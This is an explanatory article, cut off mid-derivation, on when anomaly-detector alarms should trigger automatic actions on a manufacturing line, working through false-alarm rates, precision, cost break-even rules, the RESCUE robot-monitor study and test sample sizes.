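# When to let anomaly predictions act on a manufacturing line: false alarms, missed faults and the evidence needed first

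## What an anomaly detector decides, and the two ways it can be wrong

Anomaly detection uses a statistical or machine-learning model to pick out readings or images that differ from what the model has learned as normal. Manufacturers use it to find missing parts, bad joints and machines that are wearing out. It suits factories because they have many good products to learn from and few bad ones. Wheat, v. Mohrenschildt and Habibi (2026) note in *Evaluating Anomaly Detectors for Simulated Highly Imbalanced Industrial Classification Problems* that the share of anomalies in mass production can easily fall below 1 per cent. Many detectors therefore train on normal production alone.

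An alarm can call a person. On some lines it also triggers an automatic response, such as stopping a robot or diverting a part, without a person deciding. How much a plant should automate its responses depends on how often the detector raises false alarms, how often it misses faults, and what the plant can still reverse afterwards.

### From the product to the alarm

*Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (Kim, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a station on an electric-motor line at a factory of Neuromeka, a South Korean robot maker. A worker sets motor cores on a table. A robot arm with a camera on its wrist picks one up, seats it on a worktable and pushes three power cables into holes in the motor's circuit board, with a clearance of 0.3 to 0.6 mm. A second arm solders them. Two fixed cameras watch the worktable, but they lack the resolution to show a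 stuck cable reliably. A load cell under the motor seat therefore measures force, which rises at once when a cable sticks. The solder feeder sends an electrical signal when it jams. Further down the line, workers hang a 2.5 kg load on the soldered cables for a minute and measure the resistance between each pair.

Other lines collect more data from the machines themselves. On a laboratory assembly line at the University of South Carolina, Harik, El Kalach and colleagues (2024), in *Analog and Multi-modal Manufacturing Datasets Acquired on the Future Factories Platform*, recorded joint angles, conveyor temperatures, and the opening and grip force of each robot's gripper. The gripper measurements can show that a robot is holding nothing, because its gripper is then closed with almost no force on it.

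The detector gives each reading or image a score that increases with its distance from normal. Sometimes the score is a simple measurement, such as the average brightness of an image. To check for missing or wrong cables, Neuromeka's engineers use a neural network to turn the camera image into a list of numbers, then compare it with stored lists from images in which every cable was correct. The score is the distance to the nearest stored list.

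Force signals need something else, because they change from moment to moment even when all is well. Grambow, Fenner and colleagues (2025), in *Anomaly detection for generic failure monitoring in robotic assembly, screwing and manipulation*, worked with robots that insert plugs, drive screws and polish castings. They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses a short window of signals and then rebuilds it. After training on normal runs only, the network rebuilds normal windows well and strange ones badly. For signal *i* in a window of *T* readings, the score is the average gap between each reading *x* and its rebuilt value *x′*:

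L_i = (1/T) · Σ |x(i) − x′(i)|

At 500 readings a second, a window of 100 readings covers a fifth of a second.

A threshold turns the score into an alarm. Grambow and colleagues ran the network on normal runs held out from training and used the highest score for each signal as its threshold. The robot stops as soon as any signal exceeds its threshold. A site can instead start with an alarm budget, the highest false-alarm rate it can handle. *An Explainable GNN Framework for Component-Level Anomaly Diagnosis* (2026) takes this approach, setting the threshold at the score that only the chosen share of normal readings exceeds.

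Bisheh, Moradi and colleagues (2026), in *A Data-Driven Framework for Unsupervised Monitoring of Transmission Systems*, derive the limit from statistical theory instead. Their detector judges Ford transmissions in five test phases, each with its own threshold, and five chances of a false alarm add up. If γ is the false-alarm rate they will accept for a whole transmission, and the phases err independently, each phase may have only

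α = 1 − (1 − γ)^(1/5)

With γ at 0.0027, a traditional value in quality control, α is about 0.00054. The theory converts a budget into a threshold but doesn't determine what the budget should be. A lower threshold catches more faults but raises more false alarms, and Bisheh and colleagues leave the company to choose the balance based on its tolerance for missed faults and false alarms.

The detector has to decide before the product moves on. *Integration of deep generative Anomaly Detection algorithm in high-speed industrial line* (Ferrari, Zanarini and colleagues, 2026) describes a pharmaceutical filling line where the decision has to be made within 500 milliseconds.

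### Anomalies, faults and defects

An anomaly is a reading or image that departs from what the detector has learned as normal, whether or not anything is wrong. A fault is a real problem. The International Organization for Standardization uses the word only for machines. Its *Condition monitoring and diagnostics of machines* (2012) defines a fault as the condition of a machine when a component degrades or behaves abnormally, which may lead to failure. Failure is the event in which the machine becomes unable to do its job. On an assembly line, the word "fault" also has to cover problems in the product, which are called product defects. A worn soldering tip is a machine fault, and the weak joint it leaves in a motor is a product defect. They need different remedies, since taking the motor off the line doesn't fix the tip.

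Lighting is the standard example of a harmless anomaly. A brighter lamp changes every image but leaves the products as good as before. *Renormaly* (2026) explains that changes in illumination, background or viewpoint cause false alarms by pushing normal samples away from the learned normal. Such a change is one form of drift, a change in products, sensors or conditions that makes past test results a poor guide. Checks for missing parts are also affected because they rely on the count and position of parts, and *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies* (2026) points out that parts lose contrast against the background in dimmer light. With force signals, Grambow and colleagues got false alarms when the robot merely started from a slightly different pose.

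A detector can also miss a fault because it looks normal. In the screwdriving task of Grambow and colleagues, the robot sometimes found no screw at the pickup point and carried on without one. The detector's scores distinguished those runs from good ones hardly better than chance, even though a missing screw is an obvious fault. A detector can catch a fault only if it leaves a trace in the signals the detector reads. At Ford, Bisheh and colleagues found that the company's existing model had passed two transmissions that had a warranty claim or an old reject code.

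Because an anomaly is not always a fault, maintenance staff ordinarily treat an alarm as the start of an investigation. The diagnostic procedure for machines in ISO (2025) begins with "anomaly validation", before anyone forms a hypothesis about the cause. An automatic response skips that step or leaves it to software.

### How far ahead the alarm comes

"Anomaly prediction" can mean several things, which differ widely in lead time, the time between the alarm and the moment when acting no longer helps.

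Detection concerns a fault that already exists, such as a missing part. The time left to act is however long the product stays within reach, perhaps until the next station covers the empty spot. The detector can control its own delay, which Grambow and colleagues measured at an average of 31 milliseconds for a misaligned plug and 180 milliseconds for a workpiece out of position. Many detectors of this kind contain a forecast, so they can be mistaken for tools that predict faults. *Future of Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) explains that they forecast the next readings, wait for the real ones and score the difference. Because they need the real readings, the alarm still comes after the event.

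Short-range prediction is meant to raise the alarm before an abnormal reading arrives. Shyalika, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *NSF-MAP*, predict the next reading on the South Carolina line and whether it will be abnormal. At 1.95 readings a second, that gives about half a second of warning, which could be enough to stop a gripper but hardly enough to fetch a missing part. *Short-Horizon Predictive Maintenance of Industrial Pumps Using Time-Series Features and Machine Learning* (2025) tested warnings 5, 15 and 30 minutes ahead. One model missed 12 of 39 early-warning states at five minutes and more at thirty.

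Failure prediction estimates when a part will fail, for example that a bearing will fail next week. ISO calls this prognostics, which means analysing a fault's symptoms to predict future condition and remaining life. Warnings can come hours or days ahead, but published lead times need careful reading. *Auditing Frozen-Encoder Anomaly Detection Across Mechanical Systems* (2026) re-examined a median warning of 190 minutes from tests that ran bearings until they failed. The original analysis had treated the first 20 per cent of each bearing's life as normal, and the typical alarm came just after that point. The 190 minutes therefore mostly measured how long the bearings lasted afterwards, and on a working machine nobody knows when a bearing has reached 20 per cent of its life. With a fixed period as the baseline, the learned score gave a median warning of 1.5 minutes and succeeded on six of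 nine bearings, while a classical method gave 74 minutes and succeeded on all nine.

A detector can also easily achieve a long lead time by raising many false alarms. *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings* (2026), a study of computer clusters, reports median lead times of 17 to 36 hours for its own method. A rival method caught every case of one type of fault, but fewer than one in twenty of its alarms was real. The paper's rule that earlier warning is useful only at a comparable precision or alarm budget also applies to machine tools.

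### Four outcomes

Whatever the sensor and the horizon, each judgement ends in one of four ways.

| | Fault | No fault |
|---|---|---|
| **Alarm** | Detected fault | False alarm |
| **No alarm** | Missed fault | Correct pass |

A harmless anomaly that raises an alarm counts as a false alarm, even though something did change. A missed fault escapes when the product moves on. This happened twice in 324 cable insertions at Neuromeka. The software that checks whether a cable is fully inserted gave its signal too soon, the robot carried on, and the cable later came loose. Wheat and colleagues write that a missed fault, such as a paint bubble or dangerous bacteria in food, goes to the next stage. They say false alarms cause waste and downtime, and that people eventually stop trusting the detector.

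Three rates summarise the table:

- False-alarm rate = false alarms ÷ all cases without a fault
- Detection rate (also called recall) = detected faults ÷ all faults
- Precision = detected faults ÷ all alarms

Precision and the false-alarm rate are easy to mix up because they have different denominators. In one set of 3,174 Ford transmissions, the detector of Bisheh and colleagues flagged 16. Company experts or past records supported 10 of those, so precision was 0.625. The six false alarms among more than 3,100 sound units give a false-alarm rate of about 0.2 per cent, assuming that few faults went unnoticed. The two figures differ so much because faults are rare, and a manager who heard only one would get a very different picture of the detector from a manager who heard only the other.

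The detection rate is the hardest to establish because it requires knowing about the faults that raised no alarm. Bisheh and colleagues report a recall of 1.00, but they calculated it over only the 16 flagged units, which excludes any missed faults. The full set contained four confirmed anomalies, of which only three were flagged.

For the people on the line, the number that matters is alarms per day:

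false alarms a day = false-alarm rate × normal cases judged a day

A detector that checks one good product every half-second around the clock checks 172,800 a day. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, it would raise about 173 false alarms a day, or roughly one every eight minutes. The number of false alarms also depends on whether a case is a whole product or a single window of readings. The screwdriving runs of Grambow and colleagues last about 17 seconds, and the window moves forward one reading at a time, so each screw involves some 8,500 judgements. At Ford's rate of 0.0027 per judgement, about 23 windows in every good run would exceed the threshold. These would come in bunches because neighbouring windows overlap, but a single one is enough to stop the robot.

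Research papers more often report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen fault gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal case. A value of 1 means perfect ranking and 0.5 means chance. The AUROC for the missing screw was 0.52. Because AUROC covers all thresholds at once, a plant cannot use it to predict how many alarms it will get. When someone pushed the robot arm during plug insertion, the AUROC of Grambow and colleagues' detector was close to 1. Its F1 score, which combines precision and detection rate on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.54 with the threshold taken from normal runs and 0.99 with a threshold tuned on examples of that fault.

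AUROC can also fail to reveal drift. *Reproducing INP-Former* (2026) tested one detector on inspection images from *The MVTec AD 2 Dataset* (Heckler-Kram, Neudeck and colleagues, 2025), which were taken under several kinds of lighting. One change of lighting lowered AUROC by 5.07 points out of 100 in one version of the detector and 1.72 in another. These drops may understate the effect on alarms, because AUROC was calculated by ranking faulty and normal images taken in the same light. If a new lamp raised every score by the same amount, AUROC would not change, but a threshold set under the old lamp might raise an alarm on every product.

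### What an alarm can set off

The possible responses run roughly from the least consequence to the most.

| Response | What the plant can undo |
|---|---|
| Log the alarm | Everything, since nothing on the line has changed |
| Notify a person | Everything except the time spent looking |
| Divert one part | The part can rejoin the line, unless it has gone to scrap |
| Retry a step | Often the step itself, but not the seconds or any material used up |
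| Stop the line | The line can restart, but the lost output is gone |
| Change process settings | The settings, but not the products made under them |
| Schedule a repair | The booking, until a technician opens the machine |

In shadow running, the detector logs its predictions on the live line but triggers no action. This lets a plant count false alarms before they can affect production.

The order is only rough. A ten-second stop may cost less than scrapping one expensive casting, and a retry is harmless when the robot can pull a cable back out but less so when it has already heated a joint. Neuromeka's station shows how a plant might sort its responses. When the load cell measures too much force, the robot withdraws the cable by 2.5 to 4 mm and tries again. If insertion runs past a time limit, the robot discards the cable and takes a new one. After the paper's 108-motor production run,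 the engineers added fuller monitoring for eight kinds of anomaly. The robot retries on its own only for the two that concern insertion. The other six, including a wrong motor, a failed lamp and a jammed solder feeder, stop the cell until a worker intervenes. Recovery took 4 seconds for the lamp and 310 for the feeder.

Kim and colleagues tested the scheme by introducing faults on purpose. Most checks did well, but the one for failed solder joints reached only 78 per cent over 60 trials that mixed normal and faulty cycles. Workers therefore still inspect the finished motors when they unload them, every 12 to 15 minutes.

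A second inspection of this kind changes which error a plant should worry about. Wheat and colleagues compare two layouts. In the first, the line discards flagged products and inspects the rest again, so a false alarm wastes a good product but a missed fault may still be caught. In the second, products leave the factory as soon as they pass. No later inspection will catch a missed fault, so the threshold for flagging a product should be lower.

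## When acting on an alarm costs less than ignoring it

An alarm is worth acting on if the action costs less than the loss it prevents. Because some alarms are false, a plant has to average that loss over real and false alarms alike. Let P be the precision, the share of alarms that are real faults. Let L be the loss a fault causes if nobody acts, and C the cost of the action. The plant pays C on every alarm but prevents L only on the real ones, so acting pays when

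P × L > C

Dividing the cost of the action, C, by the loss, L, gives the lowest precision at which the action is worth taking. If the action costs a quarter of the loss, at least one alarm in four must be real.

*Removable Defects* (2026) traces the rule to papers by Chow from 1957 and 1970 on when a classifier should withhold a decision, and describes the threshold as "an economic quantity, not an engineering constant". If a plant becomes able to restart its line faster, each stop costs less and the threshold for stopping should be lowered.

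### One line, three responses

Suppose a line makes 10,000 units a day, of which 10 lack a part. Its detector flags 95 per cent of the faulty units and 1 per cent of the good ones. On an average day it catches 9.5 of the 10 faults and raises 99.9 false alarms on the 9,990 good units. Only 8.7 per cent of its roughly 109 alarms are therefore real faults, a figure known as its precision.

Suppose an escaped fault costs 2,000 more than one caught and repaired in the factory, diverting a unit to a side station for a check costs 2, and stopping the line costs 500. The average preventable loss per alarm is then 0.087 × 2,000, or about 174, which is far more than the cost of diverting a unit and far less than the cost of stopping the line.

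| Response to every alarm | Cost of responding, per day | Cost of escapes, per day | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore it | 0 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Divert the unit | 219 | 1,000 | 1,219 |
| Stop the line | 54,700 | 1,000 | 55,700 |

With the same detector and threshold, one response saves the plant almost 19,000 a day, while stopping the line loses it more than 35,000. Stopping would also be impractical, because 109 ten-minute stops would take up 18 hours of the day.

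Stopping the line costs less than ignoring an alarm once precision exceeds 500/2,000, or 25 per cent. A detector that catches 9.5 real faults a day reaches that threshold with 28.5 false alarms, so its false-alarm rate must be below about 0.29 per cent. Improving the detection rate would hardly help, because finding all ten faults with the same number of false alarms would raise precision to only 9.1 per cent.

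Textbooks often write the same threshold with the costs of the two errors. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026), which deals with security alerts on computer networks, gives it as

C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

where C_FP is the cost of a false alarm and C_FN the cost of a miss. It is easy to enter the wrong number for the miss. On the example line a missed fault costs 2,000, but catching it would have cost a 500 stop, so the miss costs only 1,500 extra. The formula then gives 500/(500 + 1,500), again 25 per cent. Entering 2,000 would give 20 per cent, and the plant would stop the line too readily.

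Precision is also an average, which can hide large differences between alarms. Suppose the 30 highest-scoring alarms each day contain 9 of the real faults, and the other 79 contain the remaining half a fault on average. The first group's precision is 30 per cent, so stopping for those alarms costs less than ignoring them. The second group's precision is 0.6 per cent, which is still enough to justify a diversion that costs 2. A plant can therefore set separate thresholds for stopping and diverting.

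Stopping the line can cost less than ignoring an alarm and still not be the best option. Diverting the unit prevents the same 2,000 loss for 2, so there is no reason to stop the line for a single missing part, however certain the alarm. Stopping is worth the cost when it prevents losses that diverting can't. If the parts feeder has run empty, every following unit will lack the part too. The detector would miss about five of the next hundred units, and those five would cost 10,000.

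### Why rare faults make precision low

The false alarms on the example line come from the 9,990 good units, and their number hardly changes when faults become rarer. The number of real alarms falls in proportion. With r for the share of units that have a fault and d for the detection rate, the highest false-alarm rate at which an action still pays is

r/(1 − r) × d × (L − C)/C

The table applies this to the same detector, with the same costs for an escape and a stop.

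| Faults per 10,000 units | Real alarms | False alarms | Precision | Stopping pays below a false-alarm rate of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 114 | 99 | 54% | 3.5% |
| 60 | 57 | 99 | 36% | 1.7% |
| 10 | 9.5 | 100 | 8.7% | 0.29% |
| 1 | 0.95 | 100 | 0.9% | 0.03% |

The two upper rows correspond to published rates. Thomas and Weiss (2020), in *Economics of Manufacturing Machinery Maintenance*, surveyed about 70 American plants for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and found an average defect rate of 1.2 per cent. The largest product-quality dataset that Wheat and colleagues list, 1.18 million records from a Bosch production line, has an anomaly rate of 0.6 per cent. Both figures cover defects of every kind, so any single kind, such as one missing part, must be rarer.

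Precision also depends on where the detector is on the line. Wheat and colleagues point out that earlier quality checks remove many defective products, so the final test should see the fewest. Alarms there are therefore the least likely to be real, but a fault missed there goes straight to the customer. Repairing a bad feeder also lowers a detector's precision, even though the detector hasn't changed, because fewer of the products it checks are defective.

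Precision figures from research papers need converting before a plant can use them, because many test sets contain far more faults than a production line does. The example detector has a precision of 8.7 per cent on the line, but with the same detection and false-alarm rates it would have a precision of 99 per cent on a test set that is half faulty.

### Whether the action works, and in time

So far the sums have assumed that acting on a real alarm always prevents the loss. A diverter gate can jam, or the unit may already have passed it. If q is the chance that the action works and arrives in time, acting pays when

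P × q × L > C

If a stop prevented the loss only 80 per cent of the time, the alarm would need a precision of 31 per cent instead of 25 per cent, and a false-alarm rate below 0.21 per cent. Diverting a unit costs so little that it would be worthwhile even if it worked only one time in fifty. It is not worthwhile when the alarm comes after the unit has passed the gate, because diverting can then no longer prevent the loss (q = 0).

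A needless action can also do harm beyond its own cost. Fahrenkrog-Petersen, Tax and colleagues (2019), in *Fire Now, Fire Later*, built a cost model for alarms in office processes such as loan applications and benefit payments. Besides the cost of acting, their model has a cost that arises only when the action was unnecessary. A bank that wrongly blocks a credit card, for instance, may lose the customer. With W for that extra cost, their model gives the condition

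P × q × L > C + (1 − P) × W

In a factory, W could be the value of a good unit that is scrapped. If the example line scrapped every diverted unit without checking it, diverting would save money only if units were worth less than about 188. A side station that returns good units to the line keeps W close to zero, so the line can tolerate many false alarms.

Retrying a step carries the same risk, because the retry may spoil work that was fine. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) measured this for AI agents, programs in which a language model works through a task in steps. It compared runs of each task with and without an intervention, starting from identical conditions. In one set of question-answering runs with a small model, the intervention rescued 7 runs that would have failed and ruined 11 that would have succeeded. A robot that reheats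 a sound solder joint after a false alarm could similarly damage it.

Waiting for more evidence reduces false alarms but uses up lead time. Fahrenkrog-Petersen and colleagues tested a rule that raises an alarm only after the predicted risk has stayed above the threshold for several events in a row, and found that such delays lowered the net cost. A similar rule suits the empty feeder: the line could divert a unit after a single alarm and stop after three in a row. If false alarms occurred independently on 1 per cent of good units, three in a row would occur about once in a hundred days. In practice, needless stops would be more frequent because false alarms often come in bunches, as a failing lamp affects every image. A lamp failure that raises an alarm on every unit may be worth a stop anyway, but it needs a different repair.

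Fahrenkrog-Petersen and colleagues also allow for more than one response to the same prediction. A bank might call the customer when fraud is possible and block the card when it is nearly certain. The call costs more than an automatic block but does less harm if the suspicion is wrong. A plant faces a similar choice between sending a unit to an inspector and scrapping it immediately.

### What stops and defects cost in practice

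The figures 2,000, 2 and 500 are invented, and published figures for real plants are scarce. NIST (2024) estimates downtime in American discrete manufacturing (separate items such as machinery, cars and electronics) at 8.3 per cent of planned production time, or $245 billion. It estimates that defects cost between $32.0 billion and $58.6 billion, depending on the estimation method. NIST also cites a Swedish survey that found 13.3 per cent downtime, and warns that most of the research consists of case studies from particular industries and countries.

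The method researchers use to calculate the national cost of downtime is useful, although the totals don't give the cost of one stop. Thomas and Weiss valued downtime by the resources left idle. They multiplied the industry's spending on labour, energy, machinery and buildings by the share of planned time lost to unplanned downtime, which averaged 7.8 per cent, and by the share of that downtime that came from maintenance problems, about a third. The result for 2016 was $18.1 billion, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from $9.4 billion to $29.5 billion.

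They separately estimated that delays and defects from maintenance problems cost plants $100.2 billion in lost sales, with an interval from $33.5 billion to $166.8 billion. Some of those sales went to other American plants, so the country lost less. For a plant deciding whether to stop its own line, a lost sale is a loss even if another American plant gains it.

The cost of a stop therefore depends on whether the plant can make up the lost output. If the line has slack later in the week, a ten-minute stop costs ten minutes of wages, energy and idle machinery. If the plant sells everything it can make, the stop also costs the margin on each lost unit. The example line makes about 69 units in ten minutes, so a margin of just over 7 per unit would account for the whole 500.

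With defects, the gap between the cost of the product and the cost of the consequences is even wider. Thomas and Weiss put the value of products scrapped or reworked because of poor maintenance at $0.8 billion. The plants they surveyed also reported losing an average of 1.0 per cent of sales to these defects, which comes to about $32 billion, or forty times as much. This suggests that a defect that reaches a customer costs far more than the item itself. But the evidence is weak, because the interval for the $0.8 billion runs from $24 million to $2.7 billion and managers can only guess which sales they lost. A plant will learn more about the cost of defects that reach customers from its own warranty claims and returns.

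Estimates from the same researchers also vary with the method. The report's costs and losses add up to about $194 billion. Thomas and Weiss estimated an average of $222.0 billion in *Maintenance Costs and Advanced Maintenance Techniques in Manufacturing Machinery*, using a Monte Carlo analysis, which repeats the calculation many times with randomly drawn inputs.

Companies that sell maintenance products also publish downtime figures, and they have an interest in making downtime look expensive. Industry Today's *When Production Stops, Everything’s at Risk* (2025) cites an estimate from one of them, Fluke Reliability, that manufacturers in the United States, Britain and Germany lose up to $852 million a week. That is about $44 billion a year, less than a fifth of NIST's figure for the United States alone. Vendors' figures are therefore not always the highest, and the size of the gap suggests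 that the two sources count different things as downtime. Harmoni's *Downtime Solutions 2026*, from a seller of factory software, puts the cost of an idle hour in car making at $2.3 million, or about $640 a second. At that rate, the example's 500 would cover less than a second of stoppage. A plant that used this figure for a small assembly line would conclude that it should almost never stop the line.

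### How a second inspection changes the sum

The loss from a missed fault depends on whether a later inspection can still catch it. Wheat and colleagues' two layouts differ in this respect, and on the example line that difference can reverse the decision to act on an alarm.

Suppose the example line discards flagged units without checking them, and each good unit is worth 30. An alarm costs 2 for the diversion plus an average of 0.913 × 30 for good units lost, or about 29. If units that pass the detector go straight to the customer, each alarm prevents an average loss of 174, so discarding saves money. If a later inspection finds 90 per cent of the faults that the detector misses, the average loss from a miss falls from 2,000 to about 200. Each alarm then prevents an average loss of only 17, and discarding loses money. To break even, the plant would have to raise the threshold until precision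 reached about 14 per cent, compared with 1.6 per cent without the later inspection.

A plant can also send the flagged units to the second inspection, as the side station does. A false alarm then leads only to an extra check, so the plant can lower the threshold. *Low Cost Two-Stage Fabric Defect Detection at the Edge* (2026) sets its first-stage threshold low enough to flag all 20 defective images in a set of 249, but this also flags 49.3 per cent of the 229 good ones, about 113 images. About 85 per cent of what reaches the second stage is therefore sound fabric. The threshold was chosen using the same 249 images, so the result doesn't show how many defects the first stage would catch on new fabric. A threshold set from normal fabric alone would have flagged only about two good images, but it is not known how many defects it would have missed.

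Suppose a lower threshold raised the detection rate on the example line from 95 to 99 per cent. The plant would avoid 0.4 escapes a day, saving 800, which would pay for 400 more checks. Lowering the threshold is therefore worthwhile as long as the false-alarm rate stays below 5 per cent. At that rate, the side station would have 509 units a day to check, which would take eight and a half hours at a minute each. A person who finds almost nothing wrong all day may stop looking carefully.

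*Automated binary classification of hazelnut X-ray images* (2026) says a sorting line's threshold should depend on the capacity for reinspection, the share of defects the buyer will accept and the share of good nuts the plant wants to keep. It recommends setting the threshold using fresh lots that represent normal production.

### RESCUE: alarms compared with doing nothing

Detector tests usually measure how well alarms match faults, but rarely whether acting on the alarms helped, because a working line shows only one outcome. If an alarm stops a robot and the robot then restarts, nobody learns whether it would have finished the job without the stop.

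In a simulator, researchers can go back and try both acting on an alarm and ignoring it. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) at CSIRO, Australia's national research agency, did this with two vision-language-action models, which are neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The robots handled objects in standard simulated tasks, many with deliberate disturbances. Of the 1,562 attempts, 262 failed.

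The researchers saved the complete state of the robot and its surroundings every 8 or 10 steps. They then restarted from 10,083 of these checkpoints, several times each, which produced 128,340 branches. In some branches the robot carried on, and in others it first ran a fixed recovery routine in which it paused, sometimes lowered and opened its gripper, and backed away. The researchers used the logs of the original attempts to calculate the value of a third response, stopping and restarting the task from the beginning.

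Whether a robot could still succeed depended on its response as well as its situation. One model failed 66 of its disturbed tasks. On a cautious estimate, only 14 of those failures had a checkpoint from which carrying on had at least an even chance of success. With the recovery routine, 33 had such a checkpoint. The same routine made things worse in two deliberately weakened versions of that model. In one, the number of failures with such a checkpoint fell from 51 to 41, out of 87.

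For stopping and starting afresh, the researchers derived a break-even false-alarm rate. Below this rate, acting on alarms costs less than never intervening. With r for the share of attempts that fail and d for the share of failures that raise an alarm, it is

f* = r/(1 − r) × d × c × (T − t) / (Δ + K)

Here c is the cost of one step of robot time, T is the number of steps a failed attempt lasts, and t is the step at which the alarm comes, so ending a doomed attempt early saves c × (T − t). The denominator is the cost of a false alarm. It consists of Δ, the cost of the reset minus the cost of the time the robot no longer spends finishing the interrupted attempt, and K, the expected cost of completing the task from a fresh start. As in the formula for the production line, the odds of a fault are multiplied by what a real alarm saves and divided by what a false one costs.

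The researchers measured losses in resets and counted the robot time for a typical successful attempt as 0.1 resets. Their simplest monitor raised an alarm when the robot's hand had hardly moved for some time. On the first model, 13.7 per cent of attempts failed, and the monitor caught 87.9 per cent of the failures, on average at step 133 of 220. Each caught failure therefore saved an average of 87 steps, or 0.09 resets. Each false alarm meant a loss of 1.24 resets, about fourteen times as much. The formula gives a break-even false-alarm rate of 1.01 per cent.

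| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that fail | 13.7% | 11.4% |
| Break-even rate for an ideal detector | 2.78–3.32% | 2.02–2.39% |
| Break-even rate for this monitor | 1.01% | 0.45% |
| Its actual false-alarm rate | 7.25% | 7.04% |

Even the ideal detector in the table, which catches every failure at the first step, would be worth using only if it raised false alarms on no more than about 2 to 3.3 per cent of successful attempts. The real monitor's false-alarm rate was far above its limit, and on the first model it added 0.0835 resets per completed task, an increase of about 28 per cent over leaving the robot alone. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues had set its threshold for a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent on separate validation data, but the rate on new attempts was higher. Another monitor, a neural network that read the first model's internal signals, had the same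 5 per cent target but reached a rate of 26.5 per cent.

The researchers applied five ordinary measures of detection and timing to 15 combinations of monitor and test set, and the monitors passed in 61 of the 75 cases. But they passed in none of the 15 when tested on whether acting on the alarms cost less than never intervening. These tallies overlap and are not independent tests. One reason for the difference is that every failure in the study was a timeout at step 220, so a score that only counted elapsed time could separate failed from successful attempts perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.000. A rule that used no sensor and reset the robot at step 168 came within 0.0038 resets of never intervening and did much better than the monitor.

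The researchers also tried to make the monitors useful by sending alarms to the recovery routine instead of a reset. This cut the extra cost by factors of 3.1 to 13.4, but no monitor was clearly better than doing nothing on the two main test sets. When they chose thresholds for the lowest cost, five of eight combinations of monitor and response raised no alarms on new data. Some monitors lowered costs where failures were common. On the weakened versions of the first model, the neural-network monitor did so in three of six tests, with the largest reduction in a version that failed 34 per cent of the time.

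### From simulated robots to a production line

The 2 to 3.3 per cent figure should not become a rule for factories. In the simulations, a missed failure wasted time until the attempt timed out, and nothing defective reached a customer. On the example line, a missed fault costs a thousand times as much as a diversion, so diverting is worthwhile at false-alarm rates far above 3 per cent. Simulated robots also can't break tools or crush products, so an alarm is worth more on a line where stopping would prevent such damage than it was in *RESCUE*. The researchers assumed the costs themselves and tested only two models and four types of monitor.

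The factory is also the harder case for other reasons. The simulated robots failed in more than a tenth of their attempts, while the example line has one fault in a thousand units. If a robot on that line failed only once in a thousand attempts, and an alarm only saved some time before a restart, the same costs would give a break-even rate below 0.01 per cent. A monitor that restarts a reliable robot to save seconds is therefore unlikely to be worthwhile unless each restart costs very little. The cable station at Neuromeka comes close to that, since its robot retries by drawing the cable back a few millimetres.

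A plant can reuse the method more readily than the numbers. It can estimate every term in the formula from its own logs, provided it uses the false-alarm rate measured on new production, not the target rate. It can also compare each response with leaving the line alone. It can't replay a real assembly from partway through, so it needs another way to estimate the chance that an action works, such as introducing faults on purpose or withholding the action from randomly chosen alarms.

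### When the costs are uncertain

A production manager could object that these sums look more precise than they are, because nobody knows the cost of an escape to within a factor of ten. We can use the example to check how much this uncertainty matters.

| Cost of an escape | Loss prevented per alarm | Diverting, at 2 | Stopping, at 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 17 | Pays | Doesn't pay |
| 2,000 | 174 | Pays | Doesn't pay |
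| 20,000 | 1,737 | Pays | Pays |

The objection fails for diverting, which pays as long as an escape costs more than 23. The estimate of 2,000 could therefore be more than eighty times too high without changing the decision. Even if the false-alarm rate were really 3 per cent, an alarm would still prevent an average loss of 61.

The objection is strong for stopping, because the answer changes once an escape costs more than about 5,760, which is less than three times the estimate. Smaller errors can also change the answer if they combine. For example, stopping saves money if an escape costs 4,000 and a stop costs 250. The false-alarm rate and the fault rate are also estimates, and they may be poor ones with only ten faults a day.

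The cost of an escape is hardest to estimate when most of it comes from rare disasters. Suppose 999 of every 1,000 escapes cost almost nothing and the other leads to a recall costing 2 million. The average cost per escape is then about 2,000. With the detector diverting units, about 180 faults escape each year, so a recall would happen once every five or six years. The plant's own records might include one recall or none, and would give an estimate much too high or much too low.

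To choose a detector, a plant often needs to know only whether the ratio of false-alarm cost to missed-fault cost is above or below a threshold. *Cross-Asset Knowledge Transfer for Early Fault Detection of Data-Scarce Assets* (2026) compares detectors that apply what they have learned on one machine to another. One costs less than its closest rivals whenever a false alarm costs more than about half as much as a missed window of faulty readings. A manager may be confident that the ratio is above or below one half without knowing it exactly. According to the paper, real costs also depend on when the first alarm comes and whether each repeated alarm for the same fault costs money. Adding up the costs of separate windows leaves out both factors.

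Every threshold implies a ratio of costs, even if nobody has estimated it. If the example line stopped for every alarm at a precision of 8.7 per cent, its managers would be acting as though an escape cost at least 5,760. *Risk-Calibrated Process Capability Approval with Finite Samples* (2026), which concerns the approval of whole manufacturing processes, makes the ratio an explicit setting for this reason. As the assumed cost of accepting a bad process rises, its rule approves fewer bad processes and rejects more good ones. If the ratio is written down, the people who pay for stops and the people who handle customers' complaints can argue about the number.

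## How many test cases a claimed error rate needs

The calculations so far have treated the false-alarm rate and the detection rate as known. In practice, a plant estimates them from a limited number of good and faulty products, and even a poor detector can make no errors in a small test.

### When a test finds no errors

Suppose engineers remove a part from each of 20 products and the detector flags all 20. A detector that misses one fault in ten would still have a 12 per cent chance of doing this (0.9^20 ≈ 0.12), so the result is weak evidence that the detector misses fewer than one in ten.

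A general bound follows from the same reasoning. If the detector misses a share p of faults and the trials are independent, the chance of no misses in n trials is (1 − p)^n. The upper bound at 95 per cent confidence is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

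p ≈ 3/n

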